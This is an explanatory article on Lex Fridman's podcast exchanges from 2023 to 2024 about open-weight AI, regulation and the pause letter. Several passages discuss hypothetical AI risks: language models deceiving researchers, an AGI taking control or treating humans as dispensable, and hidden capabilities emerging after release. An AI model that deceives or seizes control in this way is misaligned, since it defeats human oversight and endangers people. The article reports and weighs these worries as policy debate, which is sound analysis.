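# Lex Fridman on open-source AI, regulation and pausing development

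## Who Lex Fridman is and how to read what he says in interviews

Lex Fridman is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the host of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme whose guests have included many of the people who build, fund and criticise artificial intelligence. Since 2023 he has returned on air to three policy questions: whether companies should release powerful AI models for anyone to download, whether governments should regulate AI before it does visible harm or only afterwards, and whether laboratories should pause training more capable systems. Most of what he has said about them comes from interviews, which are harder to interpret than an essay because a host talks for many reasons besides giving an opinion.

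### Research and the podcast

Fridman earned his doctorate at Drexel University in 2014 with a dissertation on recognising people from the way they use a computer or phone. The following year he moved to MIT's AgeLab to work on driver behaviour, and there he led engineers who developed learning algorithms for semi-autonomous cars in a collaboration with Toyota. Introducing an episode with the hacker and entrepreneur George Hotz (Lex Fridman Podcast's *George Hotz*), he said this work had led him to study "the human side of autonomy", which he had found much richer than anything a laboratory could capture. His website lists his fields as human-AI interaction, robotics and machine learning. MIT's press office confirmed to Maddy Crowell, who profiled him in the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Idiot* (2025), that he was a research scientist at the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems.

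His best-known and most disputed research is a 2019 study on which he was lead author. It found that drivers using Tesla's Autopilot stayed attentive, contrary to earlier research on how people behave when a machine does most of the work. Missy Cummings, a Duke University professor who advised the US road safety regulator, called it "deeply flawed", and the AI researcher Anima Anandkumar thought he should have sought peer review before press coverage. The paper later disappeared from MIT's website, but by then it had led to an interview with Elon Musk. Fridman said in the introduction (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk*) that Tesla's team had approached him and that he accepted on condition that he controlled the questions and chose what to release.

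That was the eighteenth episode, and CJR credits it with lifting his audience from thousands to millions. He had begun the series in 2018 as The Artificial Intelligence Podcast, with researchers and technology executives as guests, and gave it his own name in 2020. His guests now also include presidents, historians and athletes. By 2024 he had recorded more than 400 episodes, and Apple and Spotify both ranked the programme first in their technology category, according to a Fast Company article that Magzter carries. At the end of 2025 he had close to five million subscribers on YouTube. Few people have questioned so many of those who decide AI policy about it at such length. Malay Mail (2026) names Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI among the guests who have talked with him for two or three hours.

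### Three disputes

Once trained, a language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that runs them. The numbers hold what the model learned, and producing them is the expensive part. A company can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. If it publishes the file, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it, whether or not the company also discloses the training data and code. In the strict sense, open-source AI also requires the code and enough information about the data for an outsider to study and rebuild the model. Few people distinguish the two in conversation, and when Fridman and his guests speak of open source, they often mean any model whose weights are published.

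The dispute over open release starts from the fact that it can't be undone. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, cut off a user or withdraw the model. Once the model is published, the developer can't control the copies, and anyone who has one can train the safeguards out of it. Supporters accept this because they are more afraid of a handful of companies deciding what everyone else may do with a technology that affects everything. They also want outsiders to be able to inspect models and build on them without asking permission. Opponents fear that the same freedom will help people who want to make weapons or break into computer systems. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, shared both concerns in a talk from April 2023, Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He argued that open release keeps power from concentrating in the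 hands of those who build AI, but that it would be irresponsible for the powerful models to come, though the models of that day were not very capable. On this view, someone has to decide how capable a model can be before it is too dangerous to release, and deciding after the release is of little use. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, takes a harder line. "Dangerous technology should not be open source," he told a reporter after Meta released its Llama 2 model, in an article that the mailing list Nexa reposted.

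Long before AI, regulators had to choose between checking a product before it is sold and acting after it causes harm. A drug company must prove its product safe before selling it, while a chair maker mostly answers for a bad chair afterwards, through recalls and lawsuits. People who would treat AI like the chair argue that nobody can write sensible rules for harms nobody has yet seen, and that licences and compulsory tests burden small firms and volunteers most, which favours the largest companies. Others prefer the drug model because the first clear harm may be too large to learn from. Waiting for harm is tolerable when a regulator can order the product off the market, but published weights can't be recalled. Anyone who wants both open release and late regulation therefore needs some reason to think that the early harms will be small or that defenders will have time to adapt.

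A pause would act earlier still, on the training of frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Existing systems would stay in use. The best-known proposal is the pause letter, in which the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories in March 2023 to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Advocates want a pause because they think capabilities are growing faster than the research meant to keep them under control. Sceptics doubt that rivals, above all rival states, would stop too. They also point out that chips and methods would keep improving during a pause, so capabilities might jump when training resumed. Tegmark later defined the pause by a condition instead of a date. As quoted in Nexa's article, he said that laboratories should not develop more powerful models until those models can meet agreed safety standards,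 and that the work of agreeing on the standards would itself bring about the pause. That version comes close to regulation in advance, which is one reason people confuse the two. But a person can consistently want licences and no pause, or a pause on training and free release of everything already trained, so readers cannot infer Fridman's answers to all three questions from his answer to one.

### Four kinds of statement

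What Fridman says in an interview is either his own assertion, a question, a report of someone else's view, or devil's advocacy, which means arguing a position to test it without necessarily holding it. Only his own assertions are direct evidence of what he thinks.

Fridman states his own views most clearly in his solo introductions, where he has no guest to draw out or provoke. Before his 2023 conversation with Altman, he said of the present moment in the history of AI, "I believe it is a critical moment." He added that a fundamental transformation of society was coming and that "many, including me, believe it's within our lifetime" (The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*). This is plainly his opinion about how much AI will change and how soon, but it doesn't show where he stands on open-source AI, regulation or a pause in development.

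In that second remark, Fridman adds "including me" to "many believe", which makes the view his own rather than just a report of what others think. He did the same in 2024, when Donald Trump called Kamala Harris a communist on the programme and Fridman answered that plenty of listeners did not think so, "myself included". He seems to like presenting his opinion as one that many people share, so readers have to check each time whether he includes himself. If he doesn't, "a lot of people worry that" is only a report of other people's view.

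Fridman's questions are weaker evidence of his own views than they seem. He often opens with basic ones, such as what socialism or existentialism is, and listeners don't assume he is asking because he doesn't know. Similarly, a question about the dangers of open models shows that he thinks the subject is worth discussing, and perhaps that he expects his listeners to be worried about it. When a question does contain a premise, he may have taken it from the guest's last answer or from the guest's critics.

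Devil's advocacy is the hardest kind to spot. Fridman sometimes says he is doing it, as he did in 2024 with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, but he doesn't have to and won't always. One check is to compare what he says to different guests. If he argues for open release only with guests who oppose it, he may just be doing his job. The argument is more likely to be his own view if he also volunteers it to guests who already agree, since it doesn't challenge them.

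His 2023 interview with Tegmark, recorded around the launch of the pause letter, shows how a host can be credited with his guest's view. The summary service getAbstract wrote of the two men, "These experts call for a pause in AI development" (getAbstract's *Max Tegmark* (2023)). Tegmark certainly did, since his institute published the letter. The visible evidence that Fridman did is thinner. The episode page of the Lex Fridman Podcast links to the letter and marks out some 25 minutes for it, against about eleven for regulation and six and a half for open source, which shows only that he thought the proposal important. Suppose a guest says that laboratories should stop for six months, and the host asks what they would do with the time. The host has only asked a question. If he then explains what the letter demands, he is reporting a view, and if he objects that China would not stop, he may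 be playing devil's advocate. Crediting him with a call for a pause would require a sentence such as "I think they should".

Even when Fridman asserts something himself, the view may be provisional. Before a 2021 conversation with the political commentator Saagar Enjeti, he told listeners "I have no agenda" and added that when he says something it is because he is "genuinely thinking and struggling with the ideas" (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Saagar Enjeti*). Someone thinking aloud for three hours will say things he would not write down, so a view Fridman states to several guests over a year or two deserves more weight than a single remark.

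Transcripts can also introduce errors. Human typists produce the podcast's official ones, which may contain mistakes, according to the notice above Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jeff Bezos*. Unofficial ones are rougher. The Singju Post renders DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, as "Dolly", and the Enjeti transcript doesn't label the speakers and misspells both men's names. Such slips are harmless in themselves, but a missing "not", or a guest's sentence attributed to Fridman, would misrepresent what he said.

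### The quarrel over his interviewing

Journalists have complained for years that Fridman is too easy on his guests. In April 2023 Julia Black of Business Insider called his podcast a "safe space for the anti-woke tech elite" and suggested that he played up his MIT credentials to gain access. That December, Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge wrote about his interview with Jeff Bezos and described him as a "softball interviewer" with a following among that elite. The interview does begin gently, with Bezos's childhood days on his grandfather's ranch, and Fridman noted in his introduction that Bezos had never before done an interview of this kind and length. In March 2024 Ellen Huet of Bloomberg wrote, in a passage excerpted by Nieman Lab (2024), that technology companies want to "go direct" and that their ideal interviewer has a platform, perhaps works in the industry, and "isn't a journalist".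 Fridman was her leading example, though the longer extract in Talking Biz News also names the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

His MIT colleagues approve of this manner. "He's a listener. He's there to learn," the computational biologist Manolis Kellis told the Boston Globe in 2024, adding that Fridman was not pushing an agenda. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, credited him with "helping people understand science" and put him on a higher intellectual level than many science journalists. Bhaskar Sunkara, the founding editor of the socialist magazine Jacobin and a former guest, told CJR that letting people talk at length on their own terms reveals as much about their worldview as a combative interview would. Fridman says he is not a journalist.

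The two camps are partly discussing different kinds of interview. Wilczek was praising the explanation of science, while the critics' worst examples come from politics. In Crowell's account, Fridman was silent while Benjamin Netanyahu defended West Bank settlements, and nodded along to a claim by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. about CIA funding of journalism. The patience that helps a physicist explain a theory may also help a politician spread falsehoods. Neither side disputes that Fridman is warm, rarely interrupts, and seldom challenges a claim.

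That agreement is more useful than the verdicts for working out his views on AI. Fridman has been cordial to both Tegmark, who opposes the open release of dangerous models, and Zuckerberg, whose company released Llama 2. He cannot agree with both. Because his tone is the same with every guest, it doesn't show which of them he sides with, and his silence shows little more. His rare objections are better evidence because he has to depart from his usual manner to make them, as he did when he contradicted Trump.

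The need to attract guests also favours praise over criticism. Siobhan McHugh, a podcast scholar at the University of Wollongong, told CJR that the programme amounts to "glorified PR", in which flattering treatment attracts famous guests, who attract listeners. If she is even partly right, Fridman has a reason to keep harsh opinions of AI companies to himself when interviewing their chief executives. His praise for Altman's or Zuckerberg's release policies therefore deserves less weight when he offers it to them than when he offers it to a guest who thinks those policies reckless.

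## 2023: the pause letter and the first arguments over open models

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, which called for a pause in training more powerful models. Over about three weeks that spring, Fridman interviewed Altman of OpenAI, then Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the letter too weak, and then Tegmark, who had helped organise it.

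### What the letter asked for

The signatories asked every AI laboratory to begin the six-month halt at once. They feared AI-generated propaganda, the automation of most jobs, human obsolescence and society losing control of its future. They wanted laboratories to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. They also asked for lasting measures, such as independent audits before training, tracking of very capable systems and large pools of computing power, and public funding for safety research. Since nobody can measure a model's power before it exists, the institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy.

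The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI had published its image generator for anyone to download, also signed, so supporting a pause didn't imply opposing open models. Fridman said when introducing Tegmark in April that more than 50,000 people had signed, but the usual figure today is "more than 30,000". Lists like this normally grow, so the two numbers probably count different things. The institute began checking names after pranksters added false ones, and the larger figure may include signatures it had not yet verified. Fridman is not among the notable signatories usually listed, and there is no known record that he signed.

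Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that the letter didn't go far enough and that the pause should be indefinite. Altman said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and others objected that the letter focused on science-fiction scenarios at the expense of harms AI was already causing. No laboratory paused. A year later the institute noted that companies had instead invested heavily in infrastructure for still larger models, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The letter did make governments more anxious to act, which may have been its main effect.

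### Yudkowsky and Tegmark on open release

Yudkowsky has argued for some two decades that a superintelligent AI would, by default, kill everyone. His conversation with Fridman, released on 30 March as the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, includes a sixteen-minute segment on open-sourcing GPT-4. Fridman asked him to make the strongest case for openness, then made the case himself. He suggested that GPT-4 was not close to AGI, so if OpenAI disclosed its architecture, training process and data, many more people could study how such a system works and do good safety research while it was still too weak to be very dangerous.

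Yudkowsky rejected this entirely. He granted that open source is a noble ideal in other fields. But he argued that people who build something powerful that they don't understand need time to make it safe, and that publishing it gives it to everyone before anybody has had that time. He also refused to steelman the opposing view, because he thinks people should describe a position as its holder would, without improving on it. Fridman said he disagreed, and the conversation turned to whether steelmanning is a good practice.

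Fridman and Yudkowsky did not explore the difference between publishing GPT-4's weights and sharing information about the model. For safety research, Fridman mostly wanted knowledge about GPT-4, and OpenAI could have disclosed much of that, or let selected researchers examine the model, without publishing the weights. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against publishing the weights and weaker against, say, describing the training data, though he would worry that this too helps competitors catch up.

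Fridman offered the argument as a steelman, so it isn't a statement of his own view. He put a closely similar argument to Tegmark two weeks later.

Fridman introduced that interview by calling the time "a defining moment in the history of human civilization". This was his own claim, and a stronger one than he had made before talking to Altman, but it was about the importance of the moment, not the merits of a pause. He mostly asked questions about the pause, including why it should last six months. Tegmark answered in his interview that laboratories needed time to coordinate on safety and society needed time to create the right incentives. He had once hoped that nobody would have to slow down and that they could win a "wisdom race", in which the ability to manage AI would grow faster than its power. By 2023 he thought the race was going badly. In *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*,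 a clip from the same conversation, he says that capabilities had advanced faster than many people expected, while policy and technical safety research had lagged. Much of that research had assumed that AGI would need a more intelligible kind of system than a large language model.

Tegmark described the heads of the laboratories as idealistic people caught in a race to the bottom, and he didn't blame them. He called this race Moloch, after an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that drives everyone to do what none of them wants. A chief executive who slowed down alone would lose ground to rivals, and the shareholders might replace him. Public pressure on the whole industry would let all of them stop together. Tegmark cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists held back from altering human heredity even though it could have been profitable.

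The obvious objection to a pause is that China would carry on. Tegmark replied that the Chinese government also fears losing control, and had jailed a scientist who went too far in altering human genes. He added that nobody can win an AGI race, because everyone loses if anyone builds a system that nobody can control. Fridman said he would have to think about that, and neither accepted nor disputed the claim. His hesitation is understandable. If uncontrolled AGI is fatal to whoever builds it, each country has a selfish reason to stop, and no treaty has to rely on goodwill. But that holds only if governments believe the danger is real, and a government that expects to control its own system will still think the race is worth winning.

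Tegmark thought the industry could no longer safely open-source its best models. Outsiders can find and fix faults in an open model, but he judged that for models like GPT-4 the possible harm outweighed this benefit. He approved of existing safeguards meant to stop models from spreading misinformation or helping with cyberattacks, but considered those dangers small compared with the danger of an advanced system taking full control.

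Fridman's most substantial counter-argument was one he attributed to Altman. He asked whether there was "something to be said" for releasing systems often and as transparently as possible before AGI, to learn from them while they were still "somewhat dumb", and then stopping once signs of human-level intelligence appeared. The alternative, as he described it, was to develop AI behind closed doors and concentrate on safety there. He framed this as a question about Altman's view and didn't say he held it himself, but it was the second time in a fortnight that he had defended early release on the grounds that current systems were weak, so he evidently found the idea plausible.

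Altman's policy differs from open source, however. OpenAI had kept the weights of GPT-4, so it could still withdraw the model at a sign of danger, whereas a company that had published its weights could only decline to publish the next ones. Releasing early and halting later makes sense for a service, but it works for open weights only if the last model released before the halt is harmless.

Tegmark challenged the halt in his reply. He said safety researchers had long warned developers never to teach a powerful AI to write code, a first step towards improving itself, and never to connect it to the internet. Russell had added that it should learn nothing about human psychology. Developers had already done the first two, and social media companies had done the third with the algorithms that choose what people see. In other words, people had agreed on warning signs before and then ignored them.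 Fridman extended the last example instead of defending the halt. He compared social media users to rats that constantly give the algorithm signals, from which a large enough system could learn "how to control humans at scale". He was conceding a good deal to Tegmark, but about recommendation algorithms rather than the open release of language models.

### Llama and the case against restriction

By June the argument over open models had become a business decision at Meta. Zuckerberg (2023) had announced the company's first LLaMA language model on 24 February in *Zuckerberg Facebook post about the launch of LLaMA*. Meta meant it for approved researchers, but someone leaked the weights online within about a week. When Zuckerberg came on the programme, Meta had not yet decided how to release the successor. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg* lists chapters of about twelve minutes each on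 AI and the open source movement and on the next model, and a six-minute chapter on existential risk much later.

Zuckerberg argued that open software tends to become safer because more people inspect it, and that nobody looking at the models of the day would mistake them for superintelligence. Fridman had put the second premise to Yudkowsky in March. Both arguments omit the level of capability at which the answer would change.

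Meta had reason to hesitate because, according to Fortune (2024), two earlier open releases had drawn criticism from scientists and US senators. Zuckerberg consulted people who were for, against and undecided, and then, as his chief AI scientist Yann LeCun recalled, said, "Okay, we're just going to do it." Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and commercial use. Fridman's interview had therefore given him a rare chance to question the person who would make the decision while it was still open. There is no sign that the conversation affected the outcome.

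Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and now runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI, appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast later in June. The episode page links to his new essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, which argues that AI has no desires and so no motive to kill anyone, that large companies welcome regulation because it shuts out competitors, and that governments should put no barriers in the way of open-source AI. In the interview, he said that the scientific skill of the people calling for restrictions was no guide to their moral judgement about what they had invented, and that the record of such judgements was "catastrophically bad" (Glasp, *Marc Andreessen*, 2023). He also warned that the proposed policies would do "extraordinary damage", and was alarmed at the idea of air strikes on data centres (TwinMind, *Marc Andreessen*). That idea came from Yudkowsky's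 article in Time, which said that countries enforcing a worldwide ban should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it.

Andreessen's point that inventors are poor judges of the consequences of their work, if correct, is as much a reason to distrust those who say AI is safe to give away as those who say it is deadly. It supports the conclusion that nobody should restrict anything only if the burden of proof lies with the people who want restrictions, and the two sides disagree about that.

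### Guillaume Verdon and the argument for caution

In December Fridman interviewed Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had left Google and founded Extropic, which designs hardware for AI. Forbes had just revealed that Verdon was also Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous founder of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible. The conversation is the fullest record of how Fridman argued about AI policy in 2023, because Verdon opposed nearly every restriction and Fridman kept asking for some.

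Verdon considered the concentration of AI in a few hands the worst danger. He illustrated this with quantum computers, which protect fragile information by spreading it over many parts so that a local fault can't destroy it. He thought OpenAI lacked that protection, because a few board members had nearly brought the company down by dismissing Altman that November. His remedy was open-source AI. He argued that if freely available models stay close behind the best commercial ones, no company can dominate the market, and "every kid in their mom's basement" can contribute to research. He expected the market to take care of safety, because whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and customers will therefore buy reliable ones. He thought the largest companies would write regulation for their own benefit.

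Fridman questioned the link between speed and freedom that this argument depends on. In his own view, either slowing AI down or speeding it up could concentrate power or spread it. This is a good objection, because a licensing scheme might entrench OpenAI and Google, as Verdon feared, but an unrestricted race might also leave one company too far ahead for anyone to catch. Fridman asked whether there was room for "wise strategic optimism versus reckless optimism".

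Fridman then read out, without endorsing them, four recommendations from a recent paper by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others: auditors should have access to AI laboratories, a third of AI research budgets should go to safety, companies should have to take precautions when they find dangerous capabilities in a model, and they should be liable for foreseeable harm. Verdon had already agreed that companies should be liable. He expected independent auditors to appear without a law, since customers would want proof of reliability, and he thought the one-third figure was arbitrary. He also warned that if governments and the leading companies grew too close, they might form an AI cartel.

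In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Fridman also doubted that open source would guarantee against monopoly. He called keeping AI widely distributed "a delicate balance", because nobody yet knew what building AGI would take. Many companies had so far managed to follow each of OpenAI's advances, and he found the current situation encouraging. But nuclear weapons had required engineering on a scale that no individual could match, and he thought AGI might too, which could leave a single developer in sole possession of it. Verdon agreed that this should be avoided and named another weak point, the handful of firms that make advanced chips and the machines to produce them.

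When Verdon said that consumers and companies would be cautious out of self-interest, Fridman answered that in markets "there's not always perfect information, there's manipulation, there's bad faith actors". Verdon's remedy was free speech and free information. That helps a buyer choosing between products but does little for a bystander harmed by someone else's AI system, and harm to bystanders is the usual reason for regulating a dangerous product. Fridman didn't make this argument, but he did say that AI could cause very large damage through unforeseen consequences. When Verdon replied that the potential benefits were just as large, Fridman agreed.

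They also disagreed about whether it makes sense to estimate P(doom), the probability that AI kills all or most people. Verdon called such numbers sloppy. He said the future is too chaotic to predict and that evolution has made people dwell on frightening possibilities. Fridman agreed that this bias exists but still thought the exercise was useful in "a more philosophical sense, not a mathematical one", as a way to reason from history and human nature about how a powerful technology might hurt many people. He compared it to how the American founders thought hard about how power corrupts before they designed a government.

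Some of what Fridman said in favour of caution was not his own opinion. He introduced one objection, the researcher Dan Hendrycks's claim that natural selection will favour AI over humans, explicitly "as a form of argument". In the spring he had argued for early release to two men who opposed it, so some of his caution in December was probably also an attempt, as host, to present the other side.

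His fear of concentrated power is harder to explain that way, because Verdon already shared it. Fridman said, unprompted, that when a dictator takes over, "a lot of dark, bad things happen", and then challenged Verdon by asking whether AGI might become the dictator. He suggested that people might let it allocate resources because it was better at the job, and that it might come to see them as dispensable. Verdon thought that no single intelligence could manage so much information, and that systems with many layers of local control would outperform it. Fridman replied that this described human institutions, and that he hoped AGI would not have its own unique ways of failing.

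Anonymous accounts run by language models might flood public debate. Verdon, who wanted free speech for AI as well as humans, proposed that people should be able to certify that they are human without giving up their anonymity. Fridman suggested that bots should also carry a tamper-proof record of who made them, from which original model and with what further training, so that people could tell if a government was behind a million accounts. Such a record would be easiest to enforce on companies that run models on their own servers. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model can leave the record off, so platforms would have to recognise unlabelled bots and refuse them.

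The only actual regulation they discussed was President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October. Verdon said it treated open-source language models as "dual-use technologies" that the government should control, and that everybody would have to register their graphics chips. The order required much less. Developers had to report on models trained above a very high threshold of computation, and owners of very large computing clusters had to declare them. The order also called for a consultation on models with published weights. Fridman did not challenge Verdon's description and asked how much AI safety mattered to the e/acc movement. Verdon answered that he would support safety work if nobody else were doing it, but that safety was "the perfect cover" for centralising power.

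## 2024: open release now, regulation at the first sign of danger

Fridman gave his fullest account of open release and regulation on 2 June 2024, in an interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety and thinks nobody should build superintelligent AI, let alone publish it. Yampolskiy had just written *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. In the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman said that the engineers he talks to, many of whom build the leading systems, put P(doom) at around 1 to 20%, while Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99% with many more nines. The lower range is Fridman's impression from conversations, not a survey result.

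Fridman said he was "personally excited for the future" and expected it to be good, partly because of what people invent. But he said nobody should go into it "with blinders on" about the risks, including existential ones. He gave no figure of his own for those risks. More than an hour and a half later, Yampolskiy asked what probability he would put on his belief that turning a tool into an independent agent is hard. Fridman answered that it was "definitely not like 1 or 0%".

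### The wait-for-evidence view

Fridman began by reading out a post in which LeCun, then at Meta, wrote that open research and open source are the best ways to understand and reduce the risks of AI. Yampolskiy agreed that this had been true of ordinary software, which a community tests and debugs. But he thought AI was changing from a tool into an agent that makes its own decisions, and he compared publishing such a system to open-sourcing nuclear or biological weapons.

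Fridman replied that current systems are nothing like nuclear weapons. A bomb either exists or it doesn't, whereas AI improves gradually, so for some time models will be capable enough to learn from but too weak to do great harm. If developers publish them during that time, many people can explore their limits, study how they go wrong and work out how to keep them safe. Later he gave deception as an example. He expected people to catch language models in plenty of shady behaviour, which would turn a philosophical worry into a practical problem. Open models would let researchers work on that problem at scale.

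Fridman's view was that AI should be built in the open until clear harm appears, and regulated then. At some point, he said, a system would do something dramatic enough to prove that it could cause serious damage, but not enough to destroy civilisation. Then "everybody wakes up", regulators step in, and engineers build defences, if necessary on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Until that happens, in his view, nobody knows quite what to defend against. He said he had seen no example of significant damage by an intelligent AI system, and invited Yampolskiy to correct him.

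Fridman presented parts of this argument as his own, but he mostly attributed the advice to wait for a scare before regulating to other people. In his own voice, he said that current models are unlike nuclear weapons, that capability grows gradually, and that nobody had yet demonstrated serious harm. He also called it a "fundamental belief" of his that people who face a danger find ways to defend themselves, and he predicted that a scare would bring regulation. But he introduced the case for studying models in the open with the words "the idea there", and he credited the whole sequence, from open development through visible harm to regulation, to "others" and to one person whose name the transcriber couldn't make out, presumably LeCun.

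About six minutes after that summary, he said that a lot of his disagreements were "just playing Devil's Advocate to challenge your ideas", but he didn't say which ones. His earlier remarks to guests who already favoured openness give some indication of which disagreements were sincere.

### LeCun and Altman

LeCun had been on the programme in March. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman asked how Meta could recover the cost of hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips if it gave its models away and rivals could sell tuned versions of them. While asking, he said he was "a huge fan of all this". LeCun answered that Meta could earn money from its existing users and business customers, and that it also benefited from outsiders' improvements. Near the end, Fridman said he believes people are fundamentally good, so if AI, "especially open source AI", makes them smarter,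 it strengthens that goodness. He then thanked LeCun for pushing for openness.

Fridman's support for publishing the models of the time is almost certainly sincere. He can't have been playing devil's advocate, because none of this challenged LeCun. He could have been flattering a Meta executive, but he had also defended early openness to Yudkowsky, Tegmark and now Yampolskiy, who all opposed it.

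Fridman raised some doubts even when talking to LeCun. He suggested that people might become more divided if governments and voters on the left and right each had a model tuned to their liking, though he thought that would be for humans to sort out. LeCun replied that there would have to be a minimum set of guardrails that everyone accepts, with additional ones for each community. Fridman also raised biological weapons, and proposed asking whether a model makes them easier to build than a search engine does. LeCun said the studies so far suggested models didn't, and that the hard part is the laboratory work. Fridman offered the comparison tentatively, but it's the closest he came that year to saying when a developer should keep a model closed. Testers can apply it before a model is released.

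Altman's interview appeared on 18 March, shortly after Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued the company for abandoning its original mission. Fridman asked what the "open" in its name meant. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman said that he would now pick a different name, that giving people powerful tools for free was the kind of openness that mattered, and that OpenAI should open-source some things and not others. Fridman thought Musk had mischaracterised how uncertain the founders had been. He saw the lawsuit more as a statement about the future of AGI than a serious legal case, and wanted Musk to compete by making his own model, Grok, better than GPT. He credited Meta with leading the way on open release, though he noted that Llama was not state of the art. He then asked Altman for the pros and cons of open-sourcing models. Altman mentioned the demand for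 small models that people can run themselves and named no cons.

Fridman also complained that the quarrel with Musk was creating silos when laboratories should be collaborating on safety, and seemed to suggest open source as a remedy. Altman answered that collaboration was not what Musk was best known for. When Fridman asked whether he trusted himself with the power of building AGI first, Altman said that no one person should control it and that governments needed to set the rules. Fridman praised the answer and discussed the balance of power between OpenAI's board and its people, but he did not discuss government rules.

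### Yampolskiy's replies

Yampolskiy objected to the idea that developers can publish now and stop later. He said each harmless release becomes an argument for the next, so if nothing bad happens after models one, two and three, the company publishes model four. Fridman answered that people can change how they do things. That's true, but he didn't say who would want to, and a company with thousands of businesses building on its open models has a strong reason not to.

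Yampolskiy also did not expect a small disaster to prompt people to act. He had collected AI accidents until there were too many to list, and found them proportionate to what each system could do. A spell checker misspells a word, for example, and a weak game program loses a game it should draw. In another paper he argued that such accidents work like vaccines. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that if AI killed twelve people, others would point out that smoking kills more and carry on. Fridman thought the reaction would depend on how they died. He said people might accept accidents that came with useful automation, but an AI system that murdered someone would be a different matter. He cited cars, which kill 30,000 to 40,000 Americans a year and which he thought most people would rationally choose to keep. The example supports Yampolskiy's point at least as well, since it shows how many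 deaths people will tolerate from a technology they depend on.

Yampolskiy objected to the claim that capability grows gradually, saying that developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. He imagined a nine-month training run in which the system becomes superintelligent in the second month, so that it is already dangerous when testing begins. Fridman thought engineers could use their experience with GPT-4 to predict roughly what GPT-5 would do. He couldn't see a system going from helping with emails to destroying civilisation in one step, and he struggled with the idea that hidden abilities could be orders of magnitude greater than the visible ones. Yampolskiy compared hidden abilities to a savant's ability to multiply twenty-digit numbers, which nobody discovers without knowing to ask. Fridman's expectation is reasonable for most new models, but his plan would fail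 if even one model turned out to be an exception after it was published.

They also disagreed about agents. Yampolskiy contrasted a gun, which does nothing until a person uses it, with a pit bull, which can decide to attack. When Fridman replied that AI companies were building tools with no agency, Yampolskiy said, "Not yet." Fridman also said that much of the companies' talk of superintelligence was marketing. He doubted they wanted an AGI they couldn't control, because they couldn't make money from it.

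Five months later, Fridman was discussing a commercial product that acted on its own to some degree. Anthropic had taught its model Claude to operate a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. Claude was still far from the scheming agent Yampolskiy feared, but it no longer fitted Fridman's description of a tool. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, an interview with the company's chief executive, Fridman remarks that this gives Claude "the power of action" and that it could do a lot of damage as well as good. Amodei agrees, but says that the feature mainly lets Claude apply its existing abilities more widely and will become more worrying as models improve.

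Yampolskiy doubted that a Manhattan Project for defence would work, because he thought researchers had made almost no progress on the basic problem and saw no reason they would do better once the danger was closer. Fridman later said that humanity has repeatedly got itself into trouble and found a way out. Yampolskiy replied that ten times the computing power makes a better model, but that safety doesn't increase tenfold with ten times the money.

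Fridman himself gave a strong reason not to rely on quick regulation. Yampolskiy complained that makers of cars and drugs must show that their products are safe, while AI companies can deploy what they like and leave critics to prove the danger. Fridman said this was because the technology was so new and government was lagging behind. He said it was "heartbreaking" how little Congress knew when it questioned Zuckerberg and other executives about social media. Yampolskiy agreed and said this was what scared him about a plan that depends on politicians passing the right laws once AI becomes dangerous.

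### Weights that nobody can recall

Neither man mentioned that a developer can't take back published weights, though this is a more serious problem for the wait-for-evidence view than most of what Yampolskiy said. Yampolskiy thought it took two or three years to learn even a model's basic capabilities. Suppose people need two years to discover that a model can do something dangerous, and its developer publishes a stronger one every six months. By the time they find out, at least three stronger models are public, and a regulator can forbid the next release but can do nothing about those.

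Like the halt Fridman had described to Tegmark, the plan works only if the last model published before the alarm is safe enough. That is more likely if progress is gradual or AGI is a long way off. Fridman still considered AGI far away, and Yampolskiy said he could accept a disagreement that was only about decades versus years. But even if capabilities rise gradually, published models can pass the danger point if people are slow to notice or legislators are slow to act.

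Much of the plan could still work as long as open models trail closed ones, an argument Fridman came close to making when he told Altman that Llama was behind the best models. The first alarming demonstration would then probably come from a closed model, which its owner can withdraw. Governments would have some warning of what open models would soon be able to do, and could stop their release in time. But the companies that release open models are trying to close the gap.

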